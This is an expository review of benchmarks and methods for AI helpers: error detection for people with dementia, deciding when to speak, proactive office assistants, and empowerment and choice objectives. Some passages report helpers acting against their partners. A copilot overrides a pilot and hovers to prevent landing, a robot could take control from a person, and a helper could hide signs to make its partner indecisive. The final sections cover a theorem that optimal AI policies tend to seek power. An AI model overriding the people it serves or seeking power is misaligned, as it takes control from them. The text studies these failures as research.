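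In Smart Help, a person's limitation shows when an action fails. But a person with dementia may succeed at every action and still do the wrong thing. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who adds coffee powder and hot water to a cup, never stirs, and later picks up a fork to add sugar. NOPA, which drops goals that don't fit the partner's actions, could discard the correct goal after one such slip.

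HelpMeOut tests only whether the helper detects errors. The helper is given the name of the task, the layout of the home, and short symbolic descriptions of the person's actions, one at a time. After each action, it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred and identifies which of nine kinds of error have appeared so far. Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 episodes covering 50 everyday tasks, and 12,000 of the episodes contain an error.

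They based the errors on clinical studies of people with strokes, brain injuries or dementia. Their model gives each part of a task an activation, which represents how strongly the person still has it in mind:

activation = 0.48 × 0.8ᵏ + random noise

Here k counts the parts of the task in order. The person forgets a part if its activation is below 0.30. After three reductions of 20%, the average activation is about 0.25, so the person is more likely to forget later parts of a long task. If the person remembers a part, there is a 12% chance of another error, such as using the wrong tool or repeating an action. Wang and colleagues then selected episodes so that the mix of errors roughly matched the clinical rates.

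An error counts from the first step at which an observer could recognise it. The fork error counts from when the person uses the fork, and the missing stir counts from the end of the task, because she could still stir until then. The table leaves out such omissions and shows how often the first alarm came at the right step.

| Observer | First alarm at the right step | Correct episodes with a false alarm |
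|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 17% |
| Large language models with reasoning enabled | 42–50% | 30–77% |
| Best model trained on the benchmark | 38% | 12% |
| Planner that looks for departures from its plan | 5% | 62% |

The language models in the table are Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They and the people were tested on a sample of 60 episodes, and the other two rows come from the full test of 500. On the smaller sample, the best trained model found 23% of errors at the right time. The language models found more, but they did so by raising many more false alarms. The human figures come from 26 episodes with an error before the end and 30 correct ones, enough to show a large gap but not to measure it precisely.

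The planner is given the goal and raises an alarm when the person's actions make its own plan longer. This causes false alarms because people often take a roundabout route to a goal without doing anything wrong. The trained model tended to miss mistakes instead. It caught 83% of the cases in which someone opened an irrelevant cupboard and left empty-handed, but none in which someone used the wrong object or tool, since catching those requires knowledge of what the task calls for.

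False alarms would probably be more frequent in a real home. The correct episodes come from a planner that finishes one part of a task before starting the next, and they contain little harmless everyday repetition. Two clinical experts reviewed the generated errors for Wang and colleagues and judged most of them plausible, but nobody has compared the episodes with recordings of patients. A real helper would also have to recognise the actions from video, though it could use cues that HelpMeOut omits, such as hesitation or fumbling.

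### Knowing when to speak

A helper that notices its partner is looking in the wrong place can often help by telling her so. In *GOMA*, Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) studied situations in which neither agent can see everything and each may know something the other needs. GOMA (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment) is a method for deciding what to say rather than a fixed set of tasks, but its experiments test communication, which Watch-And-Help leaves out.

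At each step, the helper can share a fact, ask for one or stay silent. It predicts what the partner will do next given her current beliefs, then predicts it again as if she had learned the fact. The value of sharing the fact is

value = KL(plan after hearing it ‖ plan before) − C

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of her next actions change, and C is the cost of speaking. Silence has a value of 0, so the helper speaks only when the change is larger than the cost.

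Suppose the partner needs a plate and is equally likely to look in the cabinet or the fridge. Telling her it is in the cabinet raises the probability that she looks there from 0.5 to 1, a divergence of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If she was already 90% likely to look there, the divergence is only 0.15 bits. A helper that speaks only when the divergence exceeds 0.5 bits would speak in the first case but not the second. It would never mention a fork she doesn't need, because that wouldn't change her plan. One weakness is that the formula counts any change of plan as useful. A helper that is certain the plate is in the cabinet when it is in the dishwasher would value its message just as highly.

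Ying and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios in VirtualHome, the simulator that Watch-And-Help extends. With GOMA as the helper, the pair needed about 20 steps on average, a speedup of 0.558 over the partner alone and the highest of any helper tested. A helper based on a large language model mostly reported on its own search. For example, when asked to find a fork, it would later say that it had found one but not mention the partner's other missing objects it had seen on the way.

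Poorly chosen messages can make a helper less useful than a silent one. Ying and colleagues scored helpers in a cooking game by adding the number of steps taken to prepare a dish, the number of messages and a penalty for food that had gone cold, so a lower score is better. A silent helper scored 65.05. A helper that announced every finished subtask and regularly asked about its partner's progress scored 72.0, and GOMA scored 58.06.

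The partner's own messages may also need interpreting. HandMeThat (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) is a benchmark for instructions that are ambiguous on their own. Wang and colleagues group it with tests in which an agent works out what a person means from both her words and her behaviour. If she has just put two plates on the table and says "hand me that", her earlier actions make a fork a better guess than a sponge. Like Watch-And-Help, HandMeThat assumes that the person carries out her task competently, so her past actions are a reliable guide to her meaning.

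### Needs that nobody has stated

Smart glasses can't do physical chores, but they could offer other help before the wearer asks. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,482 recordings from 363 people, about 30 hours in total. A model receives what the wearer sees and hears, along with information from her apps and past recordings, and has to infer what she would want from the assistant, such as a text to a friend saying she will be late.

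When the test offered several possible goals to choose from, people picked the right one 93% of the time and the best model about 84%. When models had to write the goal themselves, the larger ones produced a relevant goal only about 57% of the time. The best of the smaller models, which would fit more easily on a pair of glasses, did so about 49% of the time. As with MindZero, success at choosing between given goals is a poor guide to how useful a model would be as an assistant. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that models gained less from app data, most of which was unrelated to the goal.

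In *π-BENCH* (2026), the partner is a simulated professional who uses an assistant for office work. The five users, who include a pharmacist and a law trainee, each work through 20 tasks in order. Each task begins with a short request that leaves out several requirements. Some of these requirements are new, and others follow from earlier sessions, such as a file-naming convention the user chose weeks before.

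The assistant counts as proactive about a hidden requirement if it meets the requirement without being told or asks a focused question about it. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually supplies the information. The proactivity score is the share of hidden requirements that the user didn't have to volunteer. For example, if a task has five hidden requirements and the assistant meets two unprompted, asks about one and waits to hear about the other two, it scores 3/5. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies.

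| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

The table shows four of the nine models. Kimi K2.5 could do most of the work once it knew the requirements, but it often left the user to supply them. On legal tasks that involved handing a case to someone else, the models typically drafted the document well but overlooked missing materials or follow-up steps. They averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity.

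The researchers also tested three models again after removing the earlier sessions that a task depended on. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, and completeness by only 2.5. The models had evidently used their history to anticipate requirements. An assistant that has forgotten a preference still gets full credit for asking about it again, so the fall in proactivity might have been larger if the score distinguished between remembering and asking. Irrelevant questions don't lower the proactivity score, though *π-BENCH* reports the number of turns separately.

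GPT-5.4 also simulated the users and graded part of the work, which might have favoured its own answers. Experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements they checked, so any such bias in the grading is probably small. It is harder to rule out that GPT-5.4 anticipates users better when it also simulates them.

### When doing nothing is right

These projects differ in how often inaction is the correct response, and in who or what the partner is.

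| Benchmark or method | When is doing nothing correct? | Who is the partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Help | At steps the partner can manage, but never for a whole task | A program |
| CHAIC | Never for a whole task | A program |
| GOMA | At moments when no message is worth its cost | A program, or one of 12 people |
| HelpMeOut | Throughout every episode without an error | Generated records of actions |
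| Wearable-assistant benchmark | Neither reported score measures it | 363 people, recorded beforehand |
| π-Bench | Never for a whole task | A language model |

Smart Help has 21 combinations of task and ability, and in seven of them the partner can finish the task without help. Cao and colleagues left these seven out of the test. Including them would have shown whether the helper stands back when its partner doesn't need it.

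HelpMeOut is the only one of these benchmarks in which a helper can be right to do nothing for a whole episode. Its 8,000 correct episodes resemble the control conditions in studies of children, but the helper can only raise an alarm. The episodes therefore test whether it can tell that nothing is wrong, but not whether a helper that could move objects would leave them alone. A closer equivalent to those control conditions would be a household task in which the partner throws a plate away on purpose and the helper loses points for bringing it back.

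GOMA is the only one of these projects in which a helper assisted live human partners, and they responded differently from the simulated partner. In the simulation, a helper that shared facts without considering the partner's goal did slightly better than a silent one, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With the 12 human participants, it did no better than the silent one, because they began ignoring it after too many irrelevant remarks. Participants also felt that only GOMA understood their goal. The language-model helper inferred goals by the same method but never said anything that showed it.

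Smart Help, CHAIC and HelpMeOut are meant for people with disabilities or cognitive impairments, but none tested a helper with such people as partners. CHAIC's wheelchair user follows handwritten rules, which don't specify whether she would prefer to fetch things herself once the couch is out of the way. For alarms like those HelpMeOut tests, Wang and colleagues recommend that designers set the threshold with users and caregivers instead of relying on a benchmark score. A false alarm interrupts the person and reduces her trust, while a missed alarm could leave a stove on.

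## How can an agent help without knowing the goal?

Most of the helpers described so far need an estimate of what their partner wants, and a wrong estimate can make them worse than no helper. Other-empowerment objectives don't need this estimate because the helper compares situations by how much the partner could do in them.

### Calculating empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure of success that would suit any animal or robot, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new one for each system and task. They noticed that status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets people do more things, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available. Each leaves an agent able to do many different things later, even if it doesn't yet know which it will want to do.

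They define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions starting from s, S is the state the agent perceives when the sequence ends, and I is the mutual information between them. The horizon is the number of actions in the sequence. The mutual information depends partly on how often the agent takes each sequence, and the formula uses the frequencies that maximize it.

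Suppose a partner on a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and there is a block on each side of her that she can't move. Every action leaves her in the same cell, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If a helper removes one block, she can stay or leave, which gives her 1 bit. When each action has only one possible result, as here, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach.

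| Blocks removed | Cells she can be in after one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

The first block is worth one bit and the last only 0.32, so under this measure a helper has the most reason to act when its partner has almost no options. Which block goes first makes no difference, because the calculation doesn't include where the partner wants to go.

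The maximum in the formula matters even in this small example. With one block gone, a partner who picked among her five actions at random would leave only one time in five, and her actions would give 0.72 bits of information about where she ends up. The maximum, 1 bit, comes from a mix of actions in which she leaves half the time. The formula uses that mix only to calculate the value of the state, not to predict what she will do. Some later methods instead use effective empowerment, which measures the information under the actions she tends to take.

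A longer horizon changes the values. In five steps on an open grid, she could reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. With only one of the four blocks gone, she could walk around the others and reach 32 cells, or 5 bits, so the first exit is worth far more than the other three together.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of ten steps, the cells with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all other cells. This is a good reason to expect the measure to help a partner whose destination is unknown, since a partner in such a cell has less distance to travel on average.

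The measure also counts control over things other than the agent's own position. When Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid that the agent could push and see, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 beside the box. From there it could reach some 221 combinations of its own position and the box's, whether or not it had any use for the box. The box added nothing if the agent couldn't perceive it. In *Empowerment* (2005), the same three researchers give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a person is able to make a certain neuron fire, which adds nothing to the person's empowerment if she never perceives the result.

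An agent that maximises its own empowerment moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) explain that such an agent might walk to the edge of a cliff to have the option of jumping but would not jump, because it would have few options left at the bottom. If it might slip, it would keep a little further back. It also avoids death without a separate penalty, because a dead agent's actions all have the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

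### Companions in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied the measure to a helper. They wanted computer-controlled companions that would support a player even in games whose rules and levels change, where a fixed script soon stops making sense. Their test was a simple dungeon game in which the player, the companion and any enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. On its turn, the companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

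0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the most information the companion's actions could carry about what the player later perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues call the weighted sum coupled empowerment and found the weights by experiment.

In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player would have no empowerment, so the companion shoots the enemy, even when the enemy poses no threat to the companion. In another, the player walks down a narrow corridor. The companion's own empowerment is low there because it can move in only two directions, so on that basis alone it would stay in the middle of the room. The transfer term makes it follow the player, because it can do little to affect her from a distance. When the two are close, it tends to stand diagonally from the player, where it doesn't block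 her way.

Guckelsberger and colleagues also had to repair the original formula, because with a horizon of two, the companion protected the player only if she was within two hits of death. A wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so losing health did not lower the player's empowerment until death came within the horizon. The repair makes actions in the companion's calculation fail more often as health falls. If the player can either stay put or make one move, full health gives her 1 bit of empowerment. At half health, the move succeeds only half the time and her empowerment drops to about 0.32 bits. The companion then has a reason to prevent even a minor injury.

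The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, as though she were an enemy, because it treated all her possible actions as equally likely, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues stopped it from predicting player actions that would probably leave it with no empowerment. They call this trust and consider some version of it necessary for supportive behaviour. A helper that ignores its partner's goals may therefore still need a realistic idea of how she behaves.

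Both repairs were in place for a scene in which enemies threatened the player and the companion at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, then killed the player's attacker. If the next hit would kill the player, the companion sacrificed itself to save her. Nobody wrote a rule for either case, but the weights had much the same role because they determine how much the player's options count relative to the companion's.

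This evidence shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not how often it does. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed each scene to test a particular duty of a companion and described what happened, without human players or a comparison with other companions. They suggest that including the player's empowerment lets the player's goals guide the companion, but no goal appears in the formula, so the connection depends on the game. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, states more carefully that the method should work where progress towards a goal also brings more options and influence, as when a player collects better weapons. That paper reverses the objective to create opponents, which try to reduce the player's empowerment while raising their own.

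### Asimov's laws without language

Salge and Polani proposed a similar set of measures as guidelines for robots. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. To follow them, a real robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani suggest that empowerment could produce some of the intended behaviour without any language.

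| Asimov's law | What the robot would increase | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Don't injure a human or allow one to come to harm | The human's empowerment | Removing threats and obstacles, and staying out of the way |
| Obey orders | The human's influence over what the robot perceives | Staying within reach and responding consistently |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment | Avoiding damage and places where it could get stuck |

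The first row is illustrated by a simulated room in which a laser beam stops a person from passing but doesn't affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, provided she is close enough to reach the gap within the horizon. If she is on the other side of the room, blocking the beam adds nothing to her empowerment, so the robot has no reason to do it.

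The second row reverses the transfer term used in the dungeon game, which measured the companion's influence on the player. Salge and Polani prefer to measure the human's influence on the robot because the two cannot both fully control the same thing at once, so a robot that maximised its influence on the person might take control away from her. A robot that maximised her influence on it could raise that measure by reacting consistently to her movements, and she could learn to direct it by gesture. It would not necessarily obey her, since any consistent reaction would raise the measure, including moving left whenever she points right.

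Salge and Polani present these ideas as a proof of principle and don't claim that they amount to ethical behaviour. The robot would need to know which object in its surroundings is the person, what she can do and what she can perceive. It would also need a long horizon to accept a restriction now for the sake of more freedom later, because a robot that looks only three steps ahead would account for the restriction but not the later freedom. They compare this trade-off with environmental laws, which limit what people may do today to prevent long-term damage.

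It is also unclear how to combine the three measures. If the human's empowerment always took priority, the other two would hardly ever matter, because some action would nearly always raise hers by a tiny amount. A weighted sum avoids this, but the weights are arbitrary. Salge and Polani suspect that with a long enough horizon the human's empowerment would suffice, because a robot that is broken or out of reach can't help her later. They didn't test this, and the calculation becomes much slower as the horizon grows. Their version of the formula also assumes that the human commits to a sequence of actions in advance, so it doesn't account for her ability to react to what the robot does.

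### Adding empowerment to a reward

*AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, made the partner's empowerment part of the reward for training a helper. Its researchers believed it was the first method to use the idea successfully with real people. The reward at each step is

R = R_original + c × E_partner

R_original covers anything that isn't specific to the partner's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_partner is the helper's estimate of the partner's empowerment, and c determines how much it counts.

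*AvE* illustrates the difference from goal inference with a robot that operates four doors. The partner wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal concludes, mistakenly, that she wants door B. A robot that maximises her empowerment would open both B and C. Opening door A wouldn't increase her empowerment because it is too small for her, and neither would opening door D, because it leads to the same place as C. If staying where she is counts as an outcome, opening only B gives her 1 bit of empowerment, and opening B and C gives her 1.58 bits, the same as opening all four. The robot needs to know her size and where each door leads, but not her goal.

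Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person.

### Freeing a trapped partner

*AvE* compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid. A simulated partner tries to walk straight to her goal, but blocks that she can't move trap her in a corner or in the centre. The helper can move a block to any free adjacent cell. It sees the blocks and the partner but not the goal. The trial fails if the partner hasn't reached her goal after 1,000 steps.

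The helper that infers goals assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates these probabilities when the partner acts. The researchers tested it with a short list of two candidate cells, which sometimes left out the true goal, and a long list of every cell. The other helper ignores goals. It estimates the partner's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals for each starting position.

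| Helper | Partner in a corner: success (mean steps) | Partner in the centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short list with the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, short list without it | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell on the list | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

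With a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. When the list was long or wrong, its success rate in the centre fell to about half, while the empowerment helper always succeeded. The mean step counts exclude failed trials, so the long-list helper's low mean of 2.27 covers only the half of its trials that succeeded.

The empowerment helper was probably slower because its objective did not favour opening one side before another. In the centre, removing any of the four blocks raises the partner's empowerment by the same amount, but only one or two of them stand between her and her goal.

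Goal inference failed when the helper, unsure where its partner was going, moved a block onto her goal. She walked up to the block and waited beside it. Because she had stopped moving, the helper got no new evidence about her goal and left the block there until time ran out. The two agents in Watch-And-Help who kept moving the same wine glass were stuck in a similar way, but in that case the helper ignored evidence that its goal was wrong.

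A helper that maximises empowerment would tend to move the block away again, because it occupies a cell she could otherwise step into. *AvE* therefore suggests switching to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck. A better goal-inferring helper might avoid getting stuck by treating her waiting beside a block as a sign that she wants the cell underneath it, or by not moving blocks onto any likely goal. The 50% success rate is therefore evidence against this way of inferring goals, and weaker evidence against methods such as NOPA that choose actions useful for several possible goals.

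The task also suits empowerment unusually well. Whatever her goal is, a trapped partner has to get out, so giving her more options is nearly the same as helping her. In the household tasks of Watch-And-Help, the partner can already walk anywhere and pick up anything she needs. Putting a plate on the table for her saves time, but it doesn't clearly give her any new option.

### Landing a spacecraft

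Counting outcomes is practical on a grid, but a moving vehicle's position varies continuously, so almost every simulated sequence of actions ends somewhere different. *AvE* instead simulates a few random sequences and uses the variance of the final states, because more accurate methods were too slow to use while a person was playing. This measures the variety of the person's possible futures, which other work calls choice, rather than the person's control over them.

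Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose one partner can end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, and another can choose any of five spots one metre apart. The first has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100, while the second has 2.32 bits and a variance of 2. A gusty wind would increase the variance of the final positions while reducing the partner's control. *AvE* acknowledges that using variance as a substitute assumes small, uniform noise. On the block grid, the substitute succeeded in 99% of the corner trials and all of the centre ones, but it took longer than true empowerment, with averages of 8.79 and 6.71 steps.

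The researchers used this substitute in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper is a copilot that can change the player's commands. It sees how the lander is moving and the player's last 20 commands, but not where the flags are. For the bonus, it simulates 10 random flights from the current state and computes the variance of the lander's final position.

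Both versions of the copilot received a reward for landing at the right place, and one also received the empowerment bonus with a weight of 0.001. The experiment therefore tests whether the bonus improves a copilot already rewarded for landing correctly. It doesn't test whether empowerment alone is enough, or compare the bonus with a method that explicitly infers the landing site.

The researchers first tried simulated pilots with different faults. These are the best landing rates they found for each.

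| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeats the previous command | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that gave wrong commands. Without it, the copilot made that pilot perform slightly worse, perhaps because it had learned to rely on commands that were often mistaken. Steadying the lander is useful even when the commands are a poor guide to where the pilot wants to go. The researchers tried many weights for the bonus and kept the best, which may make the simulated results look slightly better than they should.

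They then recruited 20 people, who practised alone for 25 rounds and played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. The participants landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one with the bonus (p < 0.0001). Practice during the study is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers balanced which copilot came first. The participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, which made it easier to guide to the flags.

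The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value for this difference was 0.025, but the survey tested seven such statements, which made it more likely that one would show a difference by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.175. The only difference that remained significant was that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Participants also said that it gave them less control over the side thrusters. They seem to have landed more often partly by giving up some control in exchange for stability.

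When the researchers weighted the bonus too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot, hovered and prevented landing. A hovering lander can still go in many directions, while one on the ground can hardly go anywhere, so landing reduces the bonus. At a low weight, the reward for landing outweighs this loss, and the copilot steadies the lander on its way down. The same conflict can arise whenever reaching a goal means giving up other options.

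The way the bonus is computed makes this worse. The pilot and the copilot control the same lander, but the random flights show where the lander could go, not where the pilot could take it. A copilot that ignores every command can therefore still earn the full bonus. A measure of how much the pilot's commands affected the lander would fall to zero if the copilot overrode them all.

### Control over things that don't matter

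A helper that calculates its partner's own empowerment exactly can still favour the wrong kind of help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a helper can maximise its partner's influence over things irrelevant to every goal she might have.

Suppose a person might want to enter any of four rooms, and a helper can give her one of two control panels. One has four buttons, each of which opens a different room. The other has ten light switches and opens no rooms. The buttons give her four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. The switches give her 1,024 patterns of light, or 10 bits, so a helper that maximises empowerment would give her the switches. The movable box on Klyubin and colleagues' grid also raised empowerment by adding outcomes that the agent could control.

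Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of power that Heitzig and Potham proposed. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the probability that the partner would reach it if she tried. In its simplest form, her power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that makes reliable success count for more. With the buttons, she can reach all four rooms with certainty, which gives her a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the switches, every C(g) is zero and she has no power at all. If ζ is 2, four rooms that she could each reach half the time would be worth 0 bits, while two that she could always reach and two that she never could would be worth 1 bit.

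The main result is that the guarantee works in only one direction. If the partner can reliably bring about many different outcomes that she might want, her actions must have a good deal of influence, so her empowerment can't be low. But high empowerment doesn't ensure that she can reach even one of her goals. In simulations of random environments that excluded the kinds of failure used in the proofs, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

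Empowerment also doesn't measure how well the partner can use her options. An exit she would never notice adds as much to her empowerment as one in plain view. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work for leaving out bounded rationality, people's limited ability to find and carry out the best course of action. Heitzig and Potham's measure can correct for this because it uses a model of how she would actually pursue each goal. The helper then needs that model and a list of possible goals, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. But it still doesn't have to guess which of those goals is hers.

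## Can an agent learn to widen another's choices by observation?

To calculate its partner's empowerment, a helper needs to know what each of her possible actions would do. A helper that has only watched her may not know this, but it can record where she goes and what she does there. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used such observations to reward a helper for its partner's choice, meaning the variety of future states open to her. The helper doesn't receive her reward or try to infer her goal.

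### Three estimates of choice

Discrete choice is the number of different states the partner can reach within the horizon. In a closed room of nine cells, she can reach at most nine positions. If the helper opens a door to a second room of the same size, she can reach 18, provided the horizon is long enough for her to cross both rooms.

Entropic choice is the entropy of her state at the end of the horizon, so it also depends on how likely she is to be in each state. If she goes to the kitchen 99 times in 100 and to the hall once, discrete choice counts two states, but entropic choice is about 0.08 bits. Entropic choice is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states.

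Immediate choice is the entropy of her next action. It takes the least computation to estimate, because the helper needs only the probability of each action and doesn't have to predict where she will be later. If each action leads with certainty to a different state, the entropy of her next action equals the entropy of her next state, so immediate choice is the same as entropic choice with a horizon of one step.

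Entropic choice needs a correction because the helper also affects where its partner ends up. Suppose she always tries to walk through a door that opens only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that steps on the switch at random half the time leaves her equally likely to be in either room. The entropy of her position is 1 bit, although nothing she did made the difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the entropy on the helper's actions:

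entropic choice = H(partner's state after n steps | current state, helper's actions)

In the example, anyone who knows what the helper did also knows which room the other agent is in, so entropic choice is 0 bits. If the helper stays on the switch and the other agent is equally likely to go through or stay behind, entropic choice is 1 bit. The helper can no longer earn a reward just by behaving unpredictably.

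### Variety without control

Conditioning on the helper's actions removes only the randomness that the helper introduces, so randomness from any other source still counts as choice. If random gusts push the partner into one of four cells with equal probability, her entropic choice is 2 bits, but her empowerment is 0. A helper that maximised entropic choice would therefore have an incentive to lead her into the wind.

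The table compares the measures over a horizon of one step, on a grid where the partner can step in four directions or stay put. In the first three rows, she picks each of her five actions equally often.

| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in her way | 5 states | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Blocks on all four sides | 1 state | 0 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
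| Gusts push her into one of four cells | 4 states | 2 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Nothing in her way, and she always steps towards her goal | 5 states | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

Immediate choice doesn't depend on the results of the partner's actions, so it can't distinguish a free partner from a trapped one who keeps pushing at the blocks. The estimate therefore works best with a partner who has learned which actions are pointless and stopped trying them.

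### A partner who knows what she wants

The last row of the table shows a different problem. A partner who knows exactly where she is going takes the same action every time, so her immediate choice is 0 bits even if she is free to go anywhere. Rewarding immediate choice can therefore favour indecision. This is inferred from the formula, not shown by experiment.

Suppose the partner wants to reach the kitchen and takes the left of two doors 95% of the time. The entropy of her action is 0.29 bits. If the helper took down the sign showing which door leads to the kitchen, she might choose at random, which would raise the entropy, and so the helper's reward, to 1 bit. The helper could get the same reward by blocking a direct path to her goal and making her arrive later, if that left two detours of equal length and she had no preference between them.

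Entropic choice has the same weakness because it depends on what she tends to do. Effective empowerment has it too, and is zero for a partner who always does the same thing in a given state. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure avoids this by using the mix of actions that would give her the most control. Discrete choice can also avoid it, but only if the helper counts moves she could make but doesn't. A helper that counted only the moves it had seen her make would record one reachable state in the last row, not five.

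### Do most goals benefit from more options?

A reward for choice can lead to useful help only if having more options tends to serve the partner's goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify this with a theory that other researchers developed to study whether AI systems would seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, it is

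power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function representing a goal, and V(s, R) is the total reward the agent would collect starting from s if it acted perfectly. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, and the formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. Suppose each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is so close to 1 that delay hardly matters. An agent that can settle in only one room has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 2/3 with a choice of two rooms and 3/4 with three, because it can always choose the room with the highest reward.

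Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions when the environment has a certain symmetry, meaning that the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other. For example, a left-hand door might lead to one room and a right-hand door to two, with no way back from either. For any goal that makes the left door better, swapping the reward in the left room with the reward in one of the right-hand rooms makes the right door better. If only one room contains what the agent wants, the right door is better in two of the three possible arrangements.

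Turner and colleagues use "most" in a narrow sense. They take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and count how many of these make each action better. In half or more of them, the action that keeps more options open is at least as good. They point out that some arrangements may be more likely than others in reality, which the count doesn't reflect. If people usually keep what they want in the smaller room, the theorem still holds, but a helper that sent its partner to the larger area would usually be wrong.

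The action that leads to more power also isn't always the better one. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. Two of the three final states reachable by going north can also be reached by going northeast, and going north to either of them is a detour. A helper that steered its partner north would delay her two times out of three.

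The theorem also doesn't directly cover training a helper. It concerns an agent that chooses its own actions perfectly in a finite environment, whereas a helper changes someone else's options. If the helper only adds options, a partner who acts perfectly can't end up worse off, whatever her goal, and this requires no symmetry or counting of goals. But if the helper closes off a small area to keep her in a larger one, it has to rely on a claim that holds only for most goals, and she may want something in the small area.

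Real partners don't act perfectly, and Turner and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent actually knows. Estimating choice from behaviour has a similar advantage, because it excludes exits the partner never notices, but it also misses exits she knows about and hasn't yet needed.

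Even a perfect count of reachable states can miss useful options. Suppose a partner walks through a library or a workshop into one of two gardens. In the first building, each room leads to a different garden, while in the second, each room leads to both. She has two possible positions at each stage in both buildings, so discrete choice is the same, but she can choose the room and the garden independently only in the second. Turner and colleagues use a structure like this to criticise empowerment, which in a predictable environment is the logarithm of the same count.

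### Doors and dead ends

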